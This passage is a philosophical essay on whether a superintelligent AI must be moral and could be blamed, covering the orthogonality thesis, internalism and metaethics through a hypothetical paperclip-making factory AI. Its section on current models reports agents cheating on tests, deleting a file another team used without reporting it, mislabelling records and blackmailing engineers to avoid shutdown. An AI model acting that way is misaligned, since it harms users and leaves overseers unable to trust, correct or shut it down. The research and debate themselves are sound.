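The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), doubt that a machine could be dangerous enough to kill everyone and yet be unable to question its goal. They take the usual argument for the danger to have two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first, an AI would escape our control because of its general intelligence, the ability to outperform people in nearly every field in which people think. Ethics is one of those fields. The second, the orthogonality thesis, concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence,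 the thesis then covers only part of the dangerous machine's intelligence.

Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence is not dangerous by itself. Programs that play the board game Go already have it to a superhuman degree and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step back from the game and notice that it runs on electricity and that somebody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot think that winning by bribery is less honourable than winning by superior play, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They write that the line between the thoughts it can and cannot have "seems to be arbitrary".

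If Müller and Cannon are right, their argument matters for blame as well as safety. They mention that accounts of human responsibility commonly require people to be able to respond to moral reasons. A machine with intelligence broad enough to make it deadly would also have this ability, and so would meet one common requirement for being responsible for its actions.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, though he thinks it unclear how often it would. Like Yudkowsky, he doubts that reflection would lead a paperclip maximiser to change its goal, because switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that offers the maximiser $10^{17}$ paperclips for adopting ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then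 rewrite its goal at once, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström explains the gap between the two lists of thoughts by comparing them with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A superintelligence can consider this claim but will not believe it, because part of being intelligent is avoiding false beliefs. AlphaGo+++ can likewise consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means progress towards its own goal, the claim is false whenever no game depends on whether humans survive, and a more intelligent program will reject it more reliably. But Müller and Cannon may mean something else, such as that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström thinks the program could easily see that such claims are true, and imagines it responding "Yes,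 but so what".

A realist will object that this assumes the program can recognise a real moral truth and remain unmoved. Häggström admits to making a similar assumption. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why the maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is really worth more. He answered that if a machine switched for that reason, its final goal was never paperclips, but must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. He later conceded that there is "a bit of circularity" in this answer, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind.

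Müller and Cannon show that we should not assume a dangerous AI is incapable of thinking about its goals. But the line between their two lists is not arbitrary if it separates thoughts that would change what the program does from thoughts that would not. Anyone who wants to win has a reason to act on the thought "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". "Some things are more important than me winning at Go" provides a reason only for someone who cares about one of those other things, unless internalism is true and the thought itself can supply the motive. Their objection therefore needs internalism too. They consider the reply that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, and answer partly by asking whether a superintelligence without any motivation is possible, or would be dangerous. That question does not fit the maximiser, which has no moral motivation but is extremely motivated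 to make paperclips.

Armstrong suggested a middle position to Häggström. If an AI's goal can change as it reflects, the orthogonality thesis allows it to end up with almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that every AI will end up with the goal that morality prescribes. On the middle position, there could be a few possible final goals, and an AI's starting goal would determine which one it reached. Some paperclip maximisers might then adopt the moral goal through reasoning, while others never would.

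Even if intelligent agents all converged on one morality, humans might not welcome the result. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if pleasure were all that mattered, a moral superintelligence would have strong reason to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave us the Milky Way. A machine moved by moral truth might therefore kill a town for some reason other than making paperclips, though this doesn't cast doubt on the claim that killing it for paperclips is wrong.

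### What internalists mean by a moral judgement

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) defends the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon's objection and the argument from internalism. He replies to Müller and Cannon that the thesis is only that intelligence and final goals are independent, which leaves open whether intelligence and moral reasoning are too. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, while wanting only paperclips.

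Dung treats moral responsiveness as an ability that an agent may have and not care to use. This works against anyone who infers good goals from good moral reasoning, but it is less convincing against the philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses. Railton (2020) points to evidence, including cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to ordinary facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, an engineer might not be able to remove a machine's moral responsiveness without seriously damaging its general intelligence. Railton does not say that every superintelligence must be moral, so he does not strictly contradict the thesis, but he gives a reason to expect that most would be. Responding to someone's pain may also partly consist in being moved by it. If that is what Railton means, he is denying that the ability can be neatly separated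 from the motive.

Dung gives more attention to internalism, which has many supporters. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of those specialising in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether any are true, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27% would be both realists and internalists. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to be externalists, so the actual share is probably smaller.

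Many of these internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some think that a moral judgement motivates people only if they meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Others think that a stronger motive can override the moral one. A maximiser could easily fail to meet such a condition, or have a stronger motive. Dung nevertheless grants, for the sake of argument, that sincere moral judgements motivate without exception.

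His reply relies on amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but are completely unmoved by it. Suppose a professor of moral philosophy writes admirable papers about promises and gives students wise advice, but never feels the slightest inclination to keep a promise. An externalist will say that the professor judges promise-breaking to be wrong and does not care. A strong internalist usually does not deny that such a professor could exist, but will say that these are not genuine moral judgements. On this view, the professor may use "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong.

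Strong internalism allows for a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement. Dung writes that this "is not comforting".

The argument for a moral superintelligence therefore depends on what it means to grasp a moral truth. A superintelligence could probably state a moral truth, explain it and apply it to new cases, but if that is all grasping it means, nothing guarantees that the superintelligence would care. If grasping a moral truth means making the kind of judgement that strong internalists have in mind, anyone who grasps it cares, but intelligence may not be enough to grasp it. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes a passage in which Bostrom similarly allows that a superintelligence might lack some faculty needed to comprehend moral facts fully.

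Defenders of the argument would have to show that an agent must care about morality to keep giving accurate answers about difficult and unfamiliar cases. There is some reason to think so, since a person who feels nothing for others may fail to notice that a joke was cruel. But the factory AI could presumably learn to notice cruelty by predicting how people will react, much as a deaf engineer can use instruments to tell that a machine is too loud.

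Dung still has to explain why people sometimes revise their final goals if a superintelligence would not. He first suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. On this view, a parent's love for a child is either a means to something else or not a goal at all, and both are hard to believe. He also suggests that an AI may get its goals from a process that has nothing to do with its intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and developers can choose almost any reward as long as the system earns it often enough to learn from. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in endless circles because the circles earned points, and their skill did not lead them to stop. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a machine with very broad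 abilities on such arbitrary rewards, and whether any of this applies to systems that learn in other ways.

### What current models show

Systems that play video games have no moral knowledge, so they can't show whether such knowledge leads to moral behaviour. Language models are a better test, since they can discuss ethics fluently and many now act as agents that carry out long tasks for users. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often such agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team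 was still using, and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives Gray Swan's figures for several other models: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places.

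The difference between Astra and Fable may mean little, because the score is an average over 25 scenarios. A single scenario in which Fable nearly always cheated and Astra never did would account for all of it. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are far too high for one scenario to explain, but those models may also be less capable than Astra, so the figures do not show whether equally capable models can behave so differently.

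The UK government's AI Security Institute looked more directly at whether capability makes a difference by giving models security puzzles in which they had to find a hidden "flag" without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, the rate of cheating fell from 14.1% for GPT-5.4 to 11.4% for its successor, GPT-5.5, but rose again to 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, so newer versions were not steadily better. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between capability and cheating, and that its researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. When users challenged the models about what they had done, fewer than half of the responses called it wrong. This makes it harder to say how well the models understand morality. A model that can explain why cheating is wrong, but will not call its own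 cheating wrong, may be failing to apply what it knows or may just be giving the answer its training favoured.

Training can also improve a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this. Training a model on cases much like the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. This took only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, which the researchers calculated was 28 times as efficient as using material closer to the test. They also trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models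 should act and why. This cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. Later simulations at Anthropic still turned up agents altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. This somewhat supports Railton's idea that moral understanding and moral conduct develop together. But the models could already discuss ethics before this training and sometimes resorted to blackmail anyway, so being able to say what is right was evidently not enough. Good advice also sets an example of caring about people, so we cannot tell from the result whether the reasoning or the example made the difference.

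These findings cannot settle the orthogonality thesis, because it is compatible with any number of well-behaved models as long as other kinds of agent are possible. If a model cheats half the time, someone who believes in the Tall Order can say that it is not yet intelligent enough, or that it does not really understand what it says about ethics. All these models also learned from human writing, so they are a narrow sample of possible minds. But the findings are evidence against the more practical hope that models will automatically come to behave well as they become more capable, at least over the range of capability that researchers have tested.

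### What this means for blaming the factory AI

If any good reasoner would find the moral truth, the version of the factory AI that doesn't understand morality cannot be quite as intelligent as described. It planned the takeover of a town but missed something it was well equipped to discover. Its ignorance would then seem less like a tiger's and more like that of a person who never bothered to think.

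The verdict on the comprehending version depends on which kind of internalism is true. If the whole argument works, any superintelligence makes genuine moral judgements, and these always produce a strong enough motive. The comprehending version could not then exist as a superintelligence, since a machine that intelligent would have left the reservoir alone. If moral judgements motivate only agents who are practically rational, the comprehending version could exist, but its reasoning about what to aim at would be faulty, however good it was at planning. This may be a problem for anyone who wants to condemn the AI by showing that morality is a requirement of reason, because people whose reason fails them badly, for instance through delusion, usually get less blame for what they do.

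The conscious version might have another way of learning that it should stop. If it has ever been in pain, it knows what pain is like, and it might conclude that pain is bad. It would still have to conclude that the pain of the people in the town is bad too. Some realists think this is an easy step, because the difference between oneself and others is arbitrary. But much depends on what the AI feels. If its only strong feeling were delight at each new paperclip, as in Aaronson's example, it might conclude that delight is good and make more paperclips.

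If externalism is true, or if internalism only affects which judgements we call moral, then the comprehending version of the factory AI is possible, and it is the hard case for blame. It correctly says that taking the water is wrong, and it has made no mistake that anyone could point out to it. Human wrongdoers usually deserve more blame if they knew that what they were doing was wrong. The factory AI knows that its action is wrong as well as they do, at least in the sense that it can explain why, but it has never had any inclination to act on that knowledge.

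## Whether moral requirements apply to an agent that wants only paperclips

The comprehending version of the factory AI can explain why taking the town's water is wrong, but nothing it wants gives it a reason to leave the water alone. Is it still true that it ought to leave the water alone? People don't usually check what someone wants before saying what he ought to do. If you tell a burglar that he ought not to be in your house, you don't take it back when you learn that he wants to be there. But most burglars have some desires that honesty would serve, such as staying out of prison or keeping their families' respect, and the factory AI has no such desires.

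Reasons externalists think an agent can have a reason to do something that serves nothing it cares about, and reasons internalists deny this. Reasons internalism is different from motivational internalism, which is about moral judgements.

"Ought" might also apply to an agent without giving it any reason to act. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that etiquette requires a reply in the third person to an invitation in the third person, even from a guest who finds the rule silly and has no reason to follow it. Morality might apply to the factory AI in the same way. But most people who say that the AI ought to spare the town also mean that it has a very strong reason to do so.

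### Requirements that bind whatever the agent wants

Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of what they want. Unlike "leave now if you want to catch the train", "do not murder" does not depend on a person's desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) summarises the view that knowing something is the right thing to do is enough to give me a reason to do it, and that I can know it by pure reason alone.

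Kant's best-known test is whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. Someone who borrows money on a false promise fails the test, because if everyone did so, lenders would stop believing such promises. The factory AI's principle is roughly "take whatever will make more paperclips", and it could will that everyone act on that.

Christine Korsgaard, a present-day Kantian, has an argument that is harder to evade. She argues that people who pursue goals must treat those goals as worth pursuing, and that the goals have this worth only because people chose them. They must therefore value their own capacity to choose and, to be consistent, the same capacity in other people. If the argument works, any agent with goals is committed to respecting the people in the town.

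The main objection is that the factory AI need not value its own capacity to choose, except as a means. It would let someone melt it down for wire if that led to more paperclips. A Kantian may answer that something with this attitude isn't fully a rational agent. David Enoch responds to arguments of this type by asking why anyone should care about being fully an agent. The factory AI could accept that it is only something like an agent and keep making paperclips.

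Parfit thinks we can simply see that certain facts count for or against acting, much as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. For example, the fact that an act would cause agony counts against it. Like other realists, he does not try to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. His argument begins with the agent's own pain, since even the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays seems to have a reason to avoid it. If someone can have a reason to avoid their own agony without caring about it, it is not obvious why they couldn't also have a reason to prevent other people's. Parfit adds that such reasons are not always conclusive. But in the town's case, very little weighs against the AI's reason to prevent agony, because on this view it has hardly any reason to make another 900 million paperclips.

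The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) summarises Sharon Street's well-known challenge to this kind of realism. Evolution favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors to have surviving children. If moral truths do not depend on our minds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes were also the true ones. One reader asked under the post whether mathematics has the same problem. The problem is probably less serious there, since bad arithmetic would have badly harmed our ancestors, as it would a machine. Enoch suggests in reply to Street that survival is in fact good, so evolution pushed us roughly towards the truth by making us value survival. But this relies on one of the moral beliefs that Street wants realists to justify.

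Another reader complained that realists must leave open the possibility that morality consists of counting blades of grass. If someone told the reader that it did, the reader would conclude that the speaker was talking about something other than morality. The same goes for making paperclips. A realist can reply that basic moral truths are necessary, like those of arithmetic, so they could never have been about grass. But the complaint does suggest that what we mean by "moral" is connected to what we care about.

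### Williams on reasons and motives

Bernard Williams denied that anyone has reasons of the kind Parfit describes. In *Internal and external reasons*, he uses $S$ for an agent's "subjective motivational set", which is everything that can move the agent to act. It includes loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as desires, and it need not be selfish. On his view, an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation starting from $S$ could motivate the agent to do it.

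On this view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. Williams imagines someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin. He thinks he has a reason to drink the mixture, but he doesn't. Similarly, if the water in the reservoir would corrode its machines, the factory AI has a reason to leave it alone, whether or not it knows this. The deaths of the townspeople give it no such reason, because no amount of deliberation about how to make paperclips would lead it to care about them.

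Williams's main example comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would not withdraw their claim on learning that nothing in his $S$ supports it, so they must think there is an external reason for him to enlist, one that holds whatever he wants. Williams argues against such reasons in four steps:

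1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he intentionally does. An external reason exists whether or not it motivates him, so it can explain his enlisting only if he comes to believe in it and this belief motivates him.
3. He must come to believe in it by deliberating correctly. It would not be enough for a rousing speech to sweep him along.
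4. Deliberation has to start from motives that he already has. If those motives would lead him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along. If they would not, he has nothing from which to reach the new motive by reasoning.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He calls the suggestion that Owen is being irrational "bluff". On his view, telling the factory AI that it has a reason to spare the town would be bluff too.

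Williams says that we can still call people inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, and say that things would be a lot nicer if they were different. He objects only to adding that they are irrational. But the words he allows were made for people, and some of them fit the factory AI badly. "Inconsiderate" is accurate but far too mild. The AI is hardly selfish, since it would sacrifice itself for paperclips, and it takes no pleasure in the suffering it causes, as cruel people often do.

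Critics usually attack the fourth step. A realist will say that deliberating correctly includes recognising that other people's agony matters, so an agent that never recognises this has deliberated badly, whatever it wanted at the start. Williams makes this harder to rule out because he lets imagination play a part in deliberation and admits that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". If the conscious version of the factory AI dislikes its own pain and can vividly imagine someone else's, it might have a motive from which it could reason towards concern for others, but the uncomprehending version starts only with its desire for paperclips.

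Internalists and externalists have struggled to convince each other. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* notes that some externalists rely on intuitions about particular cases, which don't persuade people who lack them. Others show that one argument for internalism is invalid, but internalism could still be true. The factory AI case illustrates the first problem. Someone who already believes in external reasons will find it obvious that the AI has a reason to spare the town, but an internalist can accept every detail of the story and deny that the AI has such a reason.

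Williams also declines to assume that "A ought to do this" means the same as "there is a reason for A to do this". Someone could therefore agree with him about reasons and still think that the factory AI ought not to take the water.

### Harman on who "ought" applies to

Gilbert Harman thinks that when we say somebody ought not to do something, or was wrong to do it, we imply that they have a reason not to do it and that they share the motives from which we are speaking. He calls such statements inner judgements. Calling an event terrible, or someone a dangerous enemy, carries no such implication.

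Harman imagines aliens who land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would rightly fight them, but they are "beyond the motivational reach" of the moral considerations we would appeal to. The factory AI is in much the same position, except that humans built it.

He argues for this partly on the grounds that such remarks sound strange, as they would if addressed to a tiger. He also thinks moral demands rest on an implicit agreement among people who each intend to act in certain ways as long as the others do. This would explain why most people regard harming someone as much worse than failing to help them. Rich and poor both gain from a rule against harm, but a strong duty to help would fall mostly on the rich, so the agreement includes only a weak one. The factory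 AI is not a party to any such agreement, and if it is powerful enough to take the town without a fight, it has nothing to gain by joining.

Harman is a relativist, but one need not be a relativist to exempt the factory AI from moral requirements. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman 1978) defines relativism about moral agents. The definition requires two people $A$ and $B$ and a moral demand $D$ such that $A$ is subject to $D$, $B$ is not, $B$ is subject to some moral demands, and no further demand on both of them explains the difference by their different situations. Drivers in England and France do not meet this definition, because the same demand, to drive on the side that law and custom require, explains why one should keep left and the other right. If the factory AI is subject to no moral demands, its case does not meet the definition either, because $B$ must be subject to some. Harman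 notes that a non-relativist may believe that infants are subject to none. Such a person could say the same of the AI and still think that every adult human is subject to the same morality.

The usual objection to Harman's theory is that it exempts the worst people from moral requirements. Harman's own example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was brought up to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and who is assigned to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. Harman accepts that telling this man he ought not to kill Ortcutt would be a misuse of language. Many people find this impossible to believe, since it implies that the less someone cares about others, the fewer things it is wrong for him to do. The theory also has trouble with children, because parents tell a toddler that he ought to share long before he cares about sharing, partly to get him to care.

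Harman would reply that his view doesn't excuse anyone. To him, "wrong" seems too weak a word for what Hitler did, and "evil" a more natural word for Hitler himself. This reserves "wrong" for criticizing people we might still hope to persuade. That is a plausible account of how we talk to people, but a less plausible one of what we say about them when they are absent or dead.

### Street's coherent Caligula

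Street defends Humean constructivism, a view related to Williams's. It implies that what an agent has reason to do depends on the agent's own evaluative standpoint, roughly everything it judges itself to have reason to do. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, illustrates this with Laura, who orders bluefin tuna. She thinks that people shouldn't eat endangered species but doesn't know that bluefin tuna is one. Her judgement that she has a reason to order it is therefore mistaken by her own standards, regardless of anyone else's.

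The hard case for Street is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who values torturing people for fun, knows all the relevant facts and has fully consistent values. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, Kantians think that no such person could exist. Realists think that he could exist and would be wrong to act on his values. Street thinks that he could exist and would have reason to torture.

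She makes this easier to accept in several ways. Real people are never so coherent, so no actual torturer can claim the same defence. If we imagined Caligula in full detail, he might seem so alien that it would no longer surprise us that he had such reasons. And because his reasons are not ours, we are still free to condemn him and stop him.

The claim that nobody is so coherent is much less reassuring about machines, because people might build a machine that is that coherent. The point about imagining the agent in detail works better for the factory AI than for Caligula. We picture Caligula as a man with a nasty streak and expect some part of him to know better. We stop expecting this of the AI once we have gone through how it ranks its plans for the reservoir. The uncomprehending version may not have an evaluative standpoint in Street's sense, since it predicts and ranks outcomes without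 judging that anything is a reason.

Critics find Street's view too relativist. Michael Bratman, quoted by Hopster, thinks it plausible that, in ordinary thinking, Caligula has no reason to torture, however wholeheartedly he endorses it. Experiments suggest that ordinary thinking is less definite when the agent is very unlike us. For *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked 223 students in New York about cases such as a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. A classmate thinks this wrong and someone else thinks it permissible. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when the other person was also a student and 4.4 when he was a member of an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon. It fell to 3.2 when the other person was a "Pentar", an alien with no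 interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The pattern was similar among 151 students in Singapore.

Hopster sums up such results by calling people "cultural absolutists, but galactic relativists". The Pentar only gave an opinion about a killing by a human. Nobody asked the students whether a Pentar would do wrong by killing someone, and they might have answered that quite differently. So the finding may support Street less than it seems to, even though a Pentar is nearly a paperclip maximiser. Moss et al. (2025) also point out that many apparently irrelevant factors affect whether people treat morality as objective, including how much agreement they think there is on the issue.

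Hopster suggests that constructivists call a moral judgement objective to the degree that it follows from many different standpoints. He thinks it is sensible, in the most extreme cases, not to count a coherent agent with very bizarre values as a moral agent. This lets a constructivist say that some moral truths hold for every moral agent, but only by excluding the agents for whom they do not hold. It also has the odd result, in the town's case, that the factory AI escapes moral requirements because its values are so far from ours.

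### If moral judgements express attitudes, or are all false

Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval or a plan never to do it, rather than describing a special kind of fact. Harman observes that someone with such a view can suppose that the principles they accept apply to everyone, so an expressivist can disapprove of killing for paperclips even when the killer does not. Kurth, in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, describes how Gibbard's version allows me to agree that your plan makes sense, perhaps because it came from an adviser you trusted, while I insist that it is incorrect. The main objection is that expressivism does not capture what people mean by a mistake. If I disapprove of the factory AI's plan and it does not, an expressivist can say that the AI is mistaken, but saying so seems to be another way of disapproving.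 Gibbard thinks that claiming objectivity for a moral judgement also puts conversational pressure on others to accept it, but the factory AI would not feel that pressure.

Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, agree with realists that calling an act wrong attributes an objective property to it, one that gives everyone a reason not to do it, whatever they want. But error theorists think that nothing has this property, so all such judgements are false. The theory doesn't exempt machines in particular, since it makes the claim that a human murderer ought to spare his victim as false as the claim that the factory AI ought to spare the town. An error theorist can still hate what happens to the town and fight to prevent it. The common objection is that we are more certain that killing a town for paperclips is wrong than we could ever be of a philosophical theory. Mackie would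 reply that people have been certain of many things that turned out to be false, and that he can explain why we find this judgement so compelling.

### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species whose members care most about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They eat, mate and work only so that they can sort pebbles. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that a heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles.

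Early Pebblesorters kept to small heaps, such as 23 or 29. Then a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his followers built many more. After some centuries, the best-educated Pebblesorters began to feel that 91 was wrong, and eventually everyone agreed and scattered the heaps, including Biko's original. They were right, since 91 = 7 × 13. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher persuaded both sides by placing a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, although neither side could have explained that 103 × 19 = 1,957.

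Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, mistakenly conclude from this history that no heap is really correct and that opinions have merely drifted. There was a fact about 91 all along, and the Pebblesorters made progress towards it. Most Pebblesorters instead conclude that a superintelligent machine would see at a glance which heaps were correct and build only those. They think that if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would have noticed its error and changed its goal to something sensible, like 101.

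The machine would understand what the Pebblesorters were aiming for better than they did, and could settle all their disputes about large heaps, but it would still have no reason to stop building heaps of 91. The version of the factory AI that understands morality is in much the same position.

Yudkowsky calls an act "p-right" if it meets the Pebblesorters' standard. Splitting a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19 is p-right, since 19 is prime and 38 is not. It is neither right nor wrong, just pointless. A human and a Pebblesorter could agree on both claims. They could also agree that saving a drowning child is right but, unless it helps with the pebbles, not p-right. They would know all the same facts and dispute none of each other's claims, but the human would be moved by what is right and the Pebblesorter by what is p-right.

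Likewise, we and the factory AI can agree that killing the town is wrong and that it produces the most paperclips. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about natural selection, which favours whatever leaves the most descendants, whether or not that is good. He sees conflicts between agents with different goals as the kind that game theory studies, in which the agents may bargain or fight but have no proposition to argue about.

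Even if each side has its own standard, Yudkowsky says that he chooses the human perspective "not because it is the human one, but because it is right". He adds that humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives. Readers objected that this is true by definition. If "good" just means what humans value, then humans will count as better, and the Pebblesorters can say just as fairly that they are p-better. One reader compared it to defining "time" as time on Earth. An astronaut who had aged one year while five passed on Earth would then be wrong to say that a year had gone by, but we would have learned nothing about time from the definition.

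Yudkowsky replies that "good" refers to particular things, such as sentient beings living, people being happy and individuals controlling their own lives, and not to whatever humans value. Humans happen to respond to these things, but that isn't what makes them good. If a drug made everyone enjoy murder, humans would have stopped caring about what is good, but murder would not have become good, just as 91 did not become prime when Biko's followers began to prize it.

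On Yudkowsky's account, humans could easily have been worse, which answers the charge that they are better by definition. But the symmetry remains, because a Pebblesorter can make the same speech about p-goodness, as Yudkowsky admits, and no further standard could decide between the two speeches. He thinks it is confused to ask for one, because any standard would again be ours, theirs or somebody else's. Those who think the purpose of morality is to settle conflicts between beings with different interests will feel that he has given up on that purpose. His account also assumes that humans mean roughly the same thing by "right". If they don't, people differ from one another in the way we differ from the Pebblesorters, though to a lesser degree.

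Yudkowsky's position falls between Parfit's and Harman's. He agrees with Parfit that killing the townspeople would be wrong whatever anyone thought about it, but he does not think that its wrongness gives every agent a reason to refrain. Harman holds a similar view about reasons and infers that "wrong" does not apply to an agent that has no reason to refrain. Yudkowsky thinks we can apply our standard to all intelligent beings, even those that won't apply it to themselves.

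### Which of the four judgements survive

| Position | Bad outcome? | Wrong act? | Blameworthy agent? | Evil agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant and Korsgaard | Yes | Yes, if the AI is a rational agent | Open | Open |
| Parfit | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| Williams | Yes | Yes, if "wrong" does not imply a reason to stop | Doubtful | Open |
| Harman | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Street | Yes, from our standpoint | Yes, from our standpoint | Open | Open |
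| Expressivism | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| Error theory | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |

Only error theorists have to deny that the deaths are bad, because calling an outcome bad does not imply that moral requirements apply to whoever caused it. Error theorists also have to deny that the AI acts wrongly, and of the others discussed here, only Harman clearly has to do the same. He can still call the AI a terrible enemy, and perhaps evil, since he allows that word for agents to whom "ought" does not apply. The word may not suit a machine that hates nobody, however.

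It is much less certain that the AI can be blamed than that it acts wrongly. Williams later argued that when we blame people, we usually treat them as having had a reason to act differently, which on his view the factory AI did not have. According to a review in Australian Book Review, Stephen Darwall thinks that moral judgements hold agents accountable for what they do, and that it is incoherent to hold people accountable unless they are capable of moral motivation. If he is right, even a realist who is certain that the AI has a reason to spare the town cannot hold it accountable without showing that it could have had a moral motive.

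## What an agent must be capable of before it can be blamed

People excuse tigers and toddlers because of what they cannot do. They may lack the moral motivation that Darwall requires, and they may lack other capacities too. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, discusses four capacities that a moral agent needs: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

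An agent can have a capacity without using it. A murderer who ignores his victim's pleas could usually have listened to them, which is partly why people blame him. So before blaming the factory AI for ignoring the town, we need to know whether it is able to do anything else.

### Intentional action

On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action when the agent's mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Throwing a vase fits this definition, but tripping and knocking it over does not. The factory AI predicts that closing a valve will leave more water for its machines, has the goal of making paperclips, and has a plan that connects the two. Whether it acts intentionally depends on whether its prediction, goal and plan count as a belief, a desire and an intention.

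Under most theories of belief, the prediction would count as a belief. Some philosophers think a belief is an internal representation of how things are. Others think it is whatever plays a belief's role in producing behaviour, or that an agent has beliefs if its behaviour makes good sense on the assumption that it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories. Psychofunctionalists may disagree, because they define belief by its role in a scientific theory of human thinking, and a machine that works very differently might have nothing that plays that role. But an intelligent alien might also lack beliefs under this definition, which is some reason to doubt it.

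In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no mental states, whether we look for internal representations or for behaviour that beliefs would explain, and therefore cannot act intentionally. She thinks future systems could.

One way to tell whether a system is an agent is to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining its behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, recommends asking whether such explanations work well. Suppose engineers block the pipe from the reservoir. A lawn sprinkler on a timer would go on opening and closing its valve. The factory AI would dig a channel, and if the engineers filled that in, it would try something else. This is hard to explain without saying that the AI wants the water and believes that these are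 ways to get it.

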